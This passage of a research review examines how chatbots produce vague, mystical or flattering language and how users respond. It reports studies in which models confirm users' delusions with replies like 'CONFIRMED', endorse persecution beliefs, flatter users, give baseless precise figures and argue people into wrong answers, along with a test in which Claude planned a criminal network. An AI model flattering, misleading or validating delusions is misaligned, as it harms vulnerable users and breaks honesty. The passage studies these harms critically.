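All these scales ask people to rate single sentences with no speaker or conversation, and nothing depends on the rating. A chatbot user, by contrast, has asked a question, often about their own life, and gets a reply that refers to what they said. Newer scales cover other kinds of language, such as business jargon in *The Corporate Bullshit Receptivity Scale* (Littrell, 2026), but share these limits. No published study appears to have given people a receptivity scale and then measured how they respond to vague answers from a chatbot.

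The closest test is *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), in which 238 people filled in sham astrology and personality assessments and played an investment game. Each person then read predictions about their future investing, which the researchers had made up but attributed to an AI, to astrology and to personality psychology. The predictions were favorable for half the participants and unfavorable for the other half.

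People generally believed the predictions, rating the validity of favourable AI predictions at an estimated 5.1 out of 7. This was about the same as for personality psychology and 0.66 points higher than for astrology. People who believed more in the paranormal rated the AI predictions higher, by about 0.4 points for each standard deviation of belief. A liking for AI had a similar effect. More analytic people were no more sceptical. They rated the AI predictions slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

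This could mean that reasoning ability protects people less from a chatbot than from an anonymous sentence. *The Effect of Analytic Cognitive Style on Credulity* (Ballová Mikušková and Čavojová, 2020) reports a different result from a similar test without AI. When 965 people received fake personal profiles attributed to either astrology or psychological testing, analytic thinkers accepted the profiles less. The two studies used different tests and texts, so it isn't clear whether the AI label made the difference. Lee and colleagues' participants also had little to reason about, because nobody can tell from a prediction about next year's investing whether it is true.

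Reasoning ability matters more when people can check an answer by thinking it through. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave people puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, with a chatbot they could consult. On about half the puzzles, the chatbot confidently gave the tempting wrong answer. In the first study, people who consulted it followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow them, and those with higher fluid intelligence were less likely.

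In their second study, with 485 people, trust again predicted whether participants followed the chatbot, but intelligence did not. That analysis seems to have combined the chatbot's right and wrong answers. Good reasoners should follow the right answers and reject the wrong ones, and these two effects would cancel out, so the result is weak evidence against the earlier finding.

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found in cross-country data and six further studies that people who understand AI less are usually more open to it. Their explanation is that AI seems magical to these people. According to Longoni's summary, the link depends on whether a task seems to need uniquely human qualities, as giving wise advice presumably does. The studies concern receptivity to AI in general, not ratings of pseudo-profound statements.

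However, people with more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more in the logic test by Fernandes and colleagues. People who know more about AI may be less ready to use a chatbot but too confident about what they achieved with it.

Users also differ in how much they care about accuracy. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates from people's choices between chatbot answers that 16% of users give no weight to how accurate an answer seems. This figure comes from a statistical model of how preferences vary, not a count of people. Tastes for hedging varied so much that many users had the opposite preference from the average user. Some people could therefore consistently prefer vague answers even if users on average did not.

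### Lasting traits and passing situations

A receptivity scale treats a person's response to vague, profound-sounding statements as a lasting trait. Its high reliability shows that people answer consistently within one sitting, but they might answer differently after a bad week or about a subject they know well.

Brown, Keefer and McGrew (2019), in *Situational Factors Influencing Receptivity to Bullshit*, tried to change people's receptivity in the laboratory. In one study, 106 students read either the fable of the tortoise and the hare or a Franz Kafka story in which a messenger never gets out of a palace. Earlier research suggested that absurd stories make people look for meaning elsewhere. Ratings of vague statements averaged 2.98 after Kafka and 2.84 after the fable, a difference that was not significant. The gap between ratings of vague statements and truisms did differ between the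 two groups, but only just significantly (p = .050).

In the second study, 375 students played an online game of catch in which computer-controlled players either included them or gradually stopped throwing them the ball. The excluded students felt rejected but rated the statements about the same as the included students did. Brown and colleagues suggest that a threatened sense of belonging raised receptivity while threatened self-esteem lowered it, so the two effects cancelled out. These two feelings had a correlation of .82, so their effects are hard to separate. According to the paper's text, receptivity fell with low mood, but the paper's correlations are in the opposite direction. Being ignored by strangers for a few minutes is also a poor model of loneliness or grief.

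There is better evidence that unfamiliarity matters. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with a language model that argued for a particular answer. People who had been less sure of their answers were easier to persuade. In one experiment, each extra ten points of confidence (out of 100) cut the odds of being persuaded by about a quarter. This fits Palod and colleagues' finding that people misplace their trust more when they can't solve a problem themselves. But a trait also mattered, because people who enjoy effortful thinking resisted persuasion best.

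Longer conversations were no more persuasive, but none lasted more than five minutes, so they can't show what happens over weeks, as in cases of users who develop delusions. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. A conversation persuaded far more people than a bare statement of the answer (67% compared with 25% where the model had been right before). The conversations contained arguments as well as friendly talk, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of talking to someone, but it does suggest that ratings of isolated sentences could underestimate how much a chatbot can impress people.

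How receptive people are may depend more on what they want to hear than on their personal traits. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, people rated bad news 1.19 points less valid than good news, a larger gap than the one between people well above and well below average in paranormal belief. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how users react to manipulative chatbot behaviour, found that people looking for confidence or encouragement liked validation even when it was somewhat deceptive. Other participants said they would double-check one-sided answers or tell the model to leave out the flattery.

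### Whether people can learn to resist

In the studies by Littrell and others, asking people to explain their ratings made them less impressed by pseudo-profound statements, but not by scientific nonsense. According to Kara-Yakoubian, it didn't work for fake headlines either. Each experiment had only 112 to 143 people, and her article mentions no group that rated the statements twice without explaining their ratings, so some of the drop may come from rating the statements a second time.

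Littrell thinks the method works only when readers know something about the subject or can tell from the writing itself that it is bogus. Otherwise, they rely on the source. Some scientific nonsense and fake news from supposed experts remained nearly as convincing as true statements from anonymous sources, even after people reflected on it.

Putting people in an analytic mood is less promising. Ballová Mikušková and Čavojová had trouble doing this. Brown and colleagues printed statements in pale, irregular fonts, which some psychologists believe makes readers think harder. This lowered ratings of vague statements and truisms by about the same amount, so people became stricter but no better at telling the two apart.

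Feedback seems to help more. People rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time instead of 20% when Shaw and Nave paid them for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, the model ended by arguing against a correct answer that the participant was confident in. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Model's earlier advice | With feedback | Without feedback |
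|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People who got feedback learned to distrust a model that had misled them. Without feedback, its record made no significant difference.

Vague advice doesn't provide feedback, because so little could show it to be wrong. Teaching people how language models fail might help, although *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) lists whether it does as an open question even for plain factual errors.

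A course could supply the missing feedback by having people practise on matched pairs of answers, one specific and one vague, and telling them after each pair which was which. The final test should use new topics and measure discernment. If it measured only receptivity, a course that taught people to rate everything low would look like a success.

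## Whether models drift toward mystical or jargon-heavy language

Some readers are easily impressed by vague text, which matters more if chatbots often write it without being asked. One way to see what a model does by default is to have two copies of it talk to each other without a user. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this in 2025, the copies ended up writing sentences much like the random ones that Pennycook and colleagues had shown to students.

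### Two copies of Claude with nothing to do

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the test report for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, describes an experiment in which researchers connected two copies of Opus 4 and gave them little more than a prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. Then they thanked each other profusely. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages. The copies often drew on Buddhism but almost never mentioned supernatural beings.

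One late message reads "consciousness recognizes consciousness, and the eternal dance continues". It would sound about as wise if "continues" were changed to "ends", so it fails the negation test.

Anthropic counted the words in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. The table shows some of the most frequent.

| Word | Average uses per conversation | Conversations containing it | Most uses in one conversation |
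|---|---|---|---|
| consciousness | 95.7 | 100% | 553 |
| always | 64.4 | 99.5% | 345 |
| dance | 60.0 | 99% | 531 |
| eternal | 53.8 | 99.5% | 342 |
| love | 52.8 | 95% | 411 |
| universe | 37.6 | 99% | 267 |

Nearly every conversation contained each of these words, so the averages don't come from a few odd cases. The emoji averages are less reliable. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but 2,725 of the about 3,000 uses came from a single conversation, and five out of six conversations had none.

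Summaries of the experiment sometimes overstate its results. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the conversations went through the whole progression. The card gives that figure only for the discussions of consciousness at the start, and uses "most" for the mystical stage.

The drift also appeared in automated alignment tests, where an auditor gave Opus 4 specific tasks or roles. About 13% of these conversations entered the mystical state within 50 turns, though the card doesn't report how many stayed there. In one conversation, the auditor tried to elicit dangerous behaviour, and the model began by planning a criminal network with tiers of darknet nodes and cryptocurrency laundering. It later wrote the characters for "one" and "emptiness" and declared that "The gateless gate stands open."

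When the researchers let the copies end the conversation at any time, the copies stopped after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but usually stopped before the conversation turned mystical. So the mysticism mostly comes from conversations that run well past the point where the model would have ended them. This makes it more relevant to people who talk to a chatbot for hours than to those who ask one question and leave.

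People outside Anthropic had noticed something similar. The post *is claude a mystic* excerpts a long run in which Claude Opus simulated a text adventure called "Banana Quest", which has no obvious spiritual content. Its author concedes that the evidence for a consistent tendency was not very convincing, because people who share such transcripts may pick the strangest ones. Anthropic's 200 conversations largely remove that concern for Opus 4.

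### Later Claude models

The subject of these conversations has changed with almost every generation of Claude. For its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models, using different phrasings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The table lists the most common topic for four of the models.

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
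|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience | 50% |

Consciousness was the main topic in fewer than 5% of the conversations with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

The way conversations ended also changed between models. Anthropic classes an ending as mystical only if it has long runs of all-caps affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Claude Opus 4.1 ended 32% of its conversations this way, and no model from the 4.5 generation onward did. Conversations with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 usually shrank to exchanges of single emoji (66% and 57%). In 55% of its conversations, Mythos Preview ended by talking repeatedly about being unable to finish. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, compared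 with 37 for Mythos Preview and 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

Only some language models therefore drifted into mysticism when left running, but getting stuck is more common across models. Anthropic notes that the conversations lack direction without an outside goal, and that even those that begin with a small invented task lose direction within a few turns.

The newer conversations may not be much more specific. In one, two copies of Mythos Preview discuss whether their uncertainty about themselves is genuine or performed, then write a sonnet about searching for solid ground. This is more coherent than a page of spirals, but it's hard to say what would show any of it to be wrong, and counting cosmic words wouldn't detect that problem.

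The table of contents in Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists no self-conversation experiment, so the card probably doesn't extend the comparison.

### Dialogues between copies of other companies' models

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on seven models from six companies, with five dialogues per model. Each dialogue opened with "Hello!" and had 60 messages, 30 from each copy. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read each finished dialogue and assigned it to one of six phases. The researchers treated the last two phases as the mystical state. These were "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression", in which the copies exchange fragments and repeated phrases.

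Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the later phase within the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. GPT-4.1 nano, Grok 4.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases. The paper prints extracts from six of the models.

| Model | Mostly mystical? | How the printed dialogue ends |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Gratitude, "peaceful silence" and the word "Complete" |
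| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | Each copy writes only "[Presence.]" |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Yes | "We met", followed by remarks on silence and truth |
| Qwen3 235B | Yes | "Forever in the quiet", repeated with variations |
| GPT-4.1 nano | No | Offers to lay out a document containing a poem |
| Grok 4.3 | No | The next appeal in an apparently invented lawsuit about a flood |

This is good evidence that the drift isn't peculiar to Anthropic's training. The exact count of four out of seven models is less certain, because each model had only five dialogues, and even five out of five would be compatible with a true rate of about half. The models also don't divide cleanly into two groups. Of the 30 dialogues from the six models other than Haiku, 21 reached the mystical phases. The four models counted as mystical produced only 20 of those 30 dialogues, so at least one of the 21 came from GPT-4.1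 nano or Grok.

The prompt may have contributed to the mystical language. It describes each copy as an AI agent talking to another AI agent, free to explore any direction "that calls to you", and includes an instruction to "engage authentically". This wording already sounds a little spiritual. But the prompt wasn't enough by itself. When the researchers kept the same prompt for DeepSeek's model but opened with an arithmetic problem instead of "Hello!", none of the three dialogues became mystical.

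The choice of judge is a more awkward problem, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own dialogues as well as those of the other models. Claude Haiku 4.5, the second judge, tracked the phases of each dialogue and was also one of the models tested. There is no obvious reason to expect either judge to favour one result, but a model that writes in a mystical register might be unusually quick or slow to recognise it. Human readers could check 35 dialogues in a few days.

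The phases also measure movement in only one direction. Grok's copies spent the end of their dialogue following the flood lawsuit through one hearing and appeal after another, opening each message with almost the same words. The judge put this dialogue in the first phase, "initialization", even though the copies had drifted a long way into legal jargon.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues' results conflict with Anthropic's figures mainly over Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the Mythos Preview card, the mystical ending disappeared with the 4.5 generation, but Lopez-Sola and colleagues found Sonnet 4.5 reaching the final phase. Different definitions probably explain much of this. Quiet talk of gratitude and silence would count as mystical under the six phases, but it contains no all-caps affirmations or celebratory emoji. The prompts also differed. If the definitions do explain the conflict, Anthropic's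 figure of zero means that the most flamboyant form of the ending has gone, and a calmer form may survive.

Models were also more likely to agree that truth is relative and that nature is conscious when a finished dialogue was still in their context, and the shift was larger than the prompt alone produced. This evidence is thin because the researchers gave that survey after only one dialogue per model. The more advanced models in the paper, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered surveys but didn't take part in the dialogues, so the results can't show how the strongest recent models behave in them.

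### Explanations of the drift

The most popular explanation is that small biases compound. In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares the conversations to an experiment with pictures. When people had ChatGPT reproduce the same picture repeatedly, everyone in it gradually turned into a caricature of a black person. Alexander suspects that the model had a bias toward adding diversity that was too slight to notice in one picture but accumulated because each new picture started from the last.

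The same could happen to tone. If every message were 5% more effusive than the last, the sixtieth would be about eighteen times as effusive as the first, although no reader could spot the difference between consecutive messages. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) gives some experimental support. It found that repeated interactions between models often change a text in ways that a single step does not reveal, and that the pull is stronger when the task is less constrained. The second finding fits the contrast between DeepSeek's "Hello!" and its arithmetic problem.

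Compounding doesn't easily explain the order of events, however. If each copy exaggerates what the other just wrote, the conversation should become more and more ecstatic, but the Claude conversations go from philosophy to ecstasy to near silence. In *Claude Finds God*, an interviewer raised this objection with two Anthropic researchers, Bowman and Fish. Bowman thought Alexander's account was about right. Fish agreed that the changes of phase don't look like a straightforward progression along a single path, and said the causes were still very uncertain. The copies may fall nearly silent simply because they have nothing more to add and can't leave the conversation.

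Knowing that leanings compound also doesn't let us predict which one will dominate. Ko and Geiping had copies of several models debate 20 policy topics for 20 turns, and found that each model tended to settle into its own style. They measured this by turning each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then calculating how far a model's final replies were from those of its nearest neighbour, relative to the spread of its own replies. They treat a score above one as a sign of separation, but the score can't fall below one, because squared distances between two groups of points already include the spread of each group. Two models whose final replies had the same average and spread would score 2, and four of the eight reported scores are lower than that.

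Models do seem to have distinctive leanings. The better evidence is that repeated debates ended in similar places, even when the copies had no side to defend. Claude Haiku 4.5 often commented on the discussion itself, and other models picked up the habit when they debated Haiku. Anthropic found the same habit in its own test of Haiku. We still need an explanation for why models' leanings are so often spiritual.

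The subject may come from training text. Two models that identify as AIs and have no task will probably fall back on what people have written about AIs, much of which concerns whether machines can be conscious. Bowman thinks that writing about language models in the training data increasingly affects how models behave. The interview also discusses "The Void", an essay by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, which argues that developers never properly defined the assistant character, so models fill in the rest from human writing of every kind.

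This explains the first topic of conversation better than it explains the bliss. It also doesn't explain why later models behaved differently. Opus 4.6 was presumably trained on the same science fiction as Opus 4, and perhaps on many articles about Claude's spiritual episodes, but it rarely made consciousness its main topic.

The third explanation is that companies train their models to be warm. Anthropic says it did not intentionally train Opus 4 to behave this way. Alexander guesses that Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and that the most natural character with those traits is "kind of a hippie". On this account, the character stays on topic when asked about something specific, such as flatworm genetics, but its small interest in consciousness and bliss takes over when it has no subject to discuss.

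Warmth would explain the gratitude, and other companies also want friendly assistants, which could be why Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen behaved similarly. But nobody appears to have varied a model's warmth while keeping everything else the same. Bowman points out that successive Claude models differ in their training text and in several parts of their later training, so it is hard to identify the cause by comparing them. For the same reason, it is hard to tell why the mystical ending disappeared after Opus 4.1.

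### Pushing a model away from its usual role

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) suggests a different explanation, that the mystical style appears as the assistant character weakens. The researchers had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and answer the same 240 questions as each one. While a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these numbers for each character and for the model as its ordinary helpful self. They then subtracted the average over all the characters from the average for the ordinary self. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

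The researchers then steered models by adding or subtracting some of that direction while the models wrote. Steering slightly away from the assistant made the models more likely to adopt whatever character the prompt described. For example, when told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen, but with steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. With stronger steering, it wrote that its name was C-17 and that it prayed to "the god of the code".

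At the extreme, Llama and Gemma both switched to mystical, poetic prose. Qwen more often invented a human life for itself. Nobody had asked for mysticism, and the prompts used characters such as lawyers and researchers.

Mysticism appeared at the end of the axis opposite the assistant. This is some evidence against the idea of a trained hippie, whose mysticism would be the assistant's warmth taken to an extreme. Lu and colleagues also steered two base models, which were trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, toward the assistant end. The models then mentioned spiritual or religious purposes less often when completing the sentence "My job is to". Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that the assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B agreed less than its base version that the world is alive and purposeful. In Llama and Gemma, then, training as an assistant seems to suppress an existing spiritual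 tendency.

Ordinary conversation can move a model along the axis too. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models stayed close to the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, particularly when the user asked the model to reflect on its own nature. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where a reply fell on the axis.

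When two copies of Claude discuss their own existence, they are having the kind of conversation that caused drift, and each is responding to the other's messages. If one copy moves slightly away from its usual role as an assistant, its reply moves the other away too, so the drift would compound. Claude's warmth might still determine the tone.

This argument is incomplete because none of the three models was a Claude model. Extreme steering also forces the activations to values that a normal conversation may never reach, so the mystical prose it produces doesn't prove that long conversations lead to the same internal state. Lu and colleagues have a technique that stops a model from moving too far from the assistant end. Applying it to two copies of a model in open-ended conversation would test the argument directly. If the conversation still ended in gratitude and silence, losing the assistant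 role would not be the cause.

### Counting nouns, adjectives and favourite words

Ordinary chatbot answers seldom use mystical phrases like "the eternal dance." People more often complain that the answers sound like a brochure or a committee report, and researchers have measured this style by counting words and grammatical constructions.

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, which *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises, Reinhart and colleagues gave models the first 500 words of human texts, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the results on 66 linguistic features. Models trained to follow instructions used nominalisations 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "commitment" from "commit". The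 models also used two to five times as many present participial clauses, as in "The shop cut its prices, attracting new customers."

The differences were much larger for some individual words. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini used "camaraderie" and "palpable" at over 100 times the human rate. Such a ratio can be large because people rarely use the word, so it is more useful for detecting a model's style than for judging how its average sentence reads.

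These differences also appear when models edit what people have written. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models revised human drafts, using 57–90% more adjectives and 40–60% fewer pronouns than the originals. People revising the same kind of draft changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models used 40–87% more adjectives. Along with the pronouns, the models' revisions lost much of the first-person experience that the writers had used as evidence. For example, a model might replace "I lost my job when the plant closed" with a sentence about the significant impact of industrial closures.

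In Reinhart and colleagues' comparison, base versions of Llama imitated human writing better than the instruction-trained versions did. Since both start from the same model, this is fairly good evidence that later training changes the style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) likewise found the best overall match to human writing in a base model, Llama 3.1. Davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, also did well, especially on one dimension of style where most other models failed.

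It is weaker evidence about preference training in particular, because that is only one part of the training that follows the base model. The davinci-002 result is also harder to interpret because davinci-002 was the last model in the comparison whose training text did not include a substantial amount written by earlier models. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares older base models with newer models that had further training, so it too mixes the effect of that training with other changes between generations. It also cites earlier work in which human news writers differed more from one another than from any of the models, so a noun-heavy sentence alone is poor evidence that a machine wrote it.

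A sentence can sound especially profound when it denies one description and replaces it with a grander one, as in "This isn't a budget. It's a promise." *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), named after the classical term for such corrections, argues that models overuse this construction. The paper attributes the overuse to web text, such as advertising copy and motivational posts, and to human raters who rewarded the pattern during preference training. The explanation about raters is an inference, as the paper acknowledges, because it compares people with trained models and includes no base models. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigate rater preferences as a possible cause of the overuse of single words.

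### Whether dense prose is vague

A noun-heavy style isn't the same thing as vagueness. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) calls ChatGPT's style "highly informationally dense" because it contains so many nouns, nominalisations and adjectives. Density in this sense describes how a text packs its words together, not how much the text rules out. Compare these sentences:

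- "The council's rejection of the application on 3 March caused the cancellation of the festival."
- "The facilitation of meaningful engagement enables the realisation of transformative outcomes."

Both sentences are full of nominalisations. Anyone with the council's minutes can check the first, but almost any event would be consistent with the second. Plain words can be just as empty, as in "Things will work out when the time is right."

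Nominalisation, or turning verbs into nouns, makes it easier to be vague. A sentence with the verb "rejected" normally needs someone to do the rejecting, but a writer can use "the rejection of the application" without specifying who acted, when, or on whom, and the sentence still looks complete. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits* makes the related point that a noun such as "snow" cannot be true or false by itself. Adding nouns therefore adds topics, but not necessarily claims that could be wrong.

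*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that models write scientific text with denser vocabulary and more complex sentences, but with fewer dates. The dates go missing because models generate fewer references and often delete existing ones when asked to improve a text. Without its source and year, a claim is harder to check even if the rest of the sentence hasn't changed, so the denser text is also vaguer.

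These studies provide less evidence about jargon. "Tapestry" and "palpable" are ornamental words, not technical ones, and a scientist may need a difficult nominalisation to make the point. To count jargon, researchers would have to decide which technical terms a particular reader could do without. To measure vagueness, they would have to count names, dates, amounts and testable claims rather than parts of speech. The existing counts do show that trained models write more formally than people, even when asked to continue or lightly edit a more personal text.

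Unlike these comparisons, conversations between two copies of Claude show that a model can drift into impressive but empty mystical language without anyone rewarding it at the time. Nobody rates the answers during these conversations, and the models' training has stopped. The tendency could still come from earlier rewards, since human raters helped train Opus 4 before the experiment. Researchers could test this by giving the same open-ended prompt to versions of one model saved just before and just after preference training. If both versions drifted equally often, the raters' preferences would be an unlikely cause.

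## Evidence from real conversations with chatbots

In a real conversation, unlike one between two copies of Claude, there is a user who might believe the chatbot's mystical talk. Researchers have looked for signs of such belief in what users type, using a large sample of ordinary conversations and the chat logs of a few people who became deluded.

### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models did most of the reading. A small Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for several risks, including "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation leaves the user with false beliefs. The rates in the table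 come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Level | What the chatbot does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Flatters the user or leaves a small factual error uncorrected | 1 in 60 |
| Moderate | Endorses a questionable belief, fails to challenge a misperception or gives biased information | 1 in 245 |
| Severe | Confirms a delusional belief or supplies made-up information | 1 in 1,300 |

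About 98% of conversations showed no reality distortion. In 0.048% of all conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted on one. That figure is probably too low, because people who act on bad advice don't always come back to tell the chatbot.

A program also grouped short descriptions of the conversations by similarity. In one group of severe cases, users claimed to be prophets, shamans, God or chosen ones, and Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "THIS IS REAL". In another, Claude agreed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting the user. The 1 in 1,300 figure for severe cases also includes persecution stories and made-up facts, so severe affirmation of a grand spiritual identity must be rarer than that.

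These rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human one, but that counts a "severe" as correct even when the person chose "moderate". Severe cases are also so rare that if the model wrongly rated just one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two thirds of the cases it rated severe would be mistakes.

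Most of the distortion doesn't look vague. Claude most often distorted reality by agreeing with what the user already believed, and a reply like "CONFIRMED" is clear. The next most common form was false precision, which is nearly the opposite of vagueness. A chatbot that gives an 85% chance of an ex-boyfriend calling by Friday has no basis for the number, but the user can check whether he called. Tarot readings and other divination, where I would expect vaguer language, were less common.

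### How users rated those conversations

Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on more than 500,000 Claude interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

Conversations got fewer thumbs up than average when they showed signs of later regret, such as a user telling Claude that they regretted sending a message it had drafted. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated their conversations above average. This makes sense, because people who think they have learned the truth have no reason to complain.

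The ratings can't show that users preferred the distortion itself. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more sceptical reply. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. The topic of conversation is a less likely explanation, since the pattern was similar across topics.

Distorting conversations also became more common in the rated sample, rising sharply around June 2025. This was soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the model whose copies drifted into mysticism when left to talk to each other. It is unclear whether the new model contributed to the rise, because the rise took several months and Sharma and colleagues could not separate the effect of new models from changes in who was using Claude and who was rating it.

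### The chat logs of nineteen people

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied far fewer people in much more detail. They collected the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot or whose families reported it. One of the 19 died by suicide. They found these people through a public survey, a support group called the Human Line Project, and referrals from journalists. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and the longest has more than 121,000.

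The researchers read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes for what a message might contain. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read every message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted. To check the model, people coded 20 messages for each code. The table gives the average rate across the 19 logs for some of the codes. The figures in brackets show how many of the messages the model flagged in the check were also flagged by most of the human coders.

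| What the message contains | Chatbot's messages | User's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Praise or encouragement for the user | 65.0% (15 of 18) | – |
| Mystical or pseudoscientific themes | 41.7% (13 of 14) | 19.3% (8 of 13) |
| Historic or cosmic importance for the user or their ideas | 37.5% (4 of 13) | – |
| Belief in something delusional | 29.4% (9 of 12) | 15.5% (8 of 12) |
| A claim or hint that the chatbot is sentient | 21.2% (13 of 14) | 20.6% (7 of 12) |

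The chatbots wrote about mystical themes roughly twice as often as the users did, and the check suggests the true gap may be wider. The figure for cosmic importance is much less reliable. If people confirmed only 4 in 13 of the flagged messages in the full set, the true rate would be closer to 12% than 37.5%. The human coders also agreed little with each other on that code.

The logs have no comparison group. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, and they did not apply the same codes to ordinary users' conversations with the same chatbots. Praise appeared in 65% of messages, but it might be as common in ordinary conversations, such as those about planning a holiday.

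The codes don't measure vagueness either. A message counts as mystical because of its theme, so "Your late grandmother will send you a telepathic message at noon tomorrow" would qualify, although it is specific enough to turn out false. One message can also combine praise, a false claim and empty language. The codebook gives this example of attributing cosmic importance: "You didn't birth an AI uprising. You birthed the age of conscious emergence." This flatters the user, encourages a delusion, and makes a claim so vague that it is hard to say what would count against it. If the user believed it, we couldn't tell from the log which of these features was responsible.

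Some of the summaries suggest that empty language played a part. One user asked for mind-blowing insights about philosophy and reality, and the chatbot responded with increasingly mystical physics, including a "Stillness Wave Theory" that they then developed together. Another user asked the chatbot to disregard reality, and they conversed in obscure metaphors. But a third case began with an ordinary factual error. The chatbot gave the user a wrong explanation of physics, and the user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future.

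*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a test with simulated users, contains the clearest remark about vagueness. ChatGPT's fancy language at first led a rater to think it was reinforcing a delusion, but on a closer reading the rater found that "the content itself was the same thing over and over again".

### Who starts it and who keeps it going

The mystical language often comes from the user first. One of the 19 gave the chatbot a lot of text about AI consciousness and superintelligence. Another invented a form of mysticism while writing stories about cosmology, then asked the chatbot to play a prophet and help write its sacred texts. Similarly, the most common pattern in the Claude study was for users to seek confirmation and build on it when they got it. A chatbot that answers such a user in the same style is partly continuing the text it was given.

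*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same 19 logs to estimate how much each side influenced the other. In their statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later messages more likely to endorse one too. This effect fades at a steady rate, and the effects of several messages add up. The table shows the estimates for each kind of influence. The half-life is the number of further messages from the side being influenced before the effect falls by half.

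| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life in messages | Average push over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from a user had a strong effect on the chatbot, but only about a fifth of that effect was left one reply later. The chatbot's earlier replies had a weaker effect on its later ones at first, but this effect lasted longer and built up, and on average it was the largest of the four. The last column is in log-odds, where 1.09 means that the odds of a reply endorsing a delusion roughly triple. So it seems that users set off sudden rises in delusional content and chatbots prolong them.

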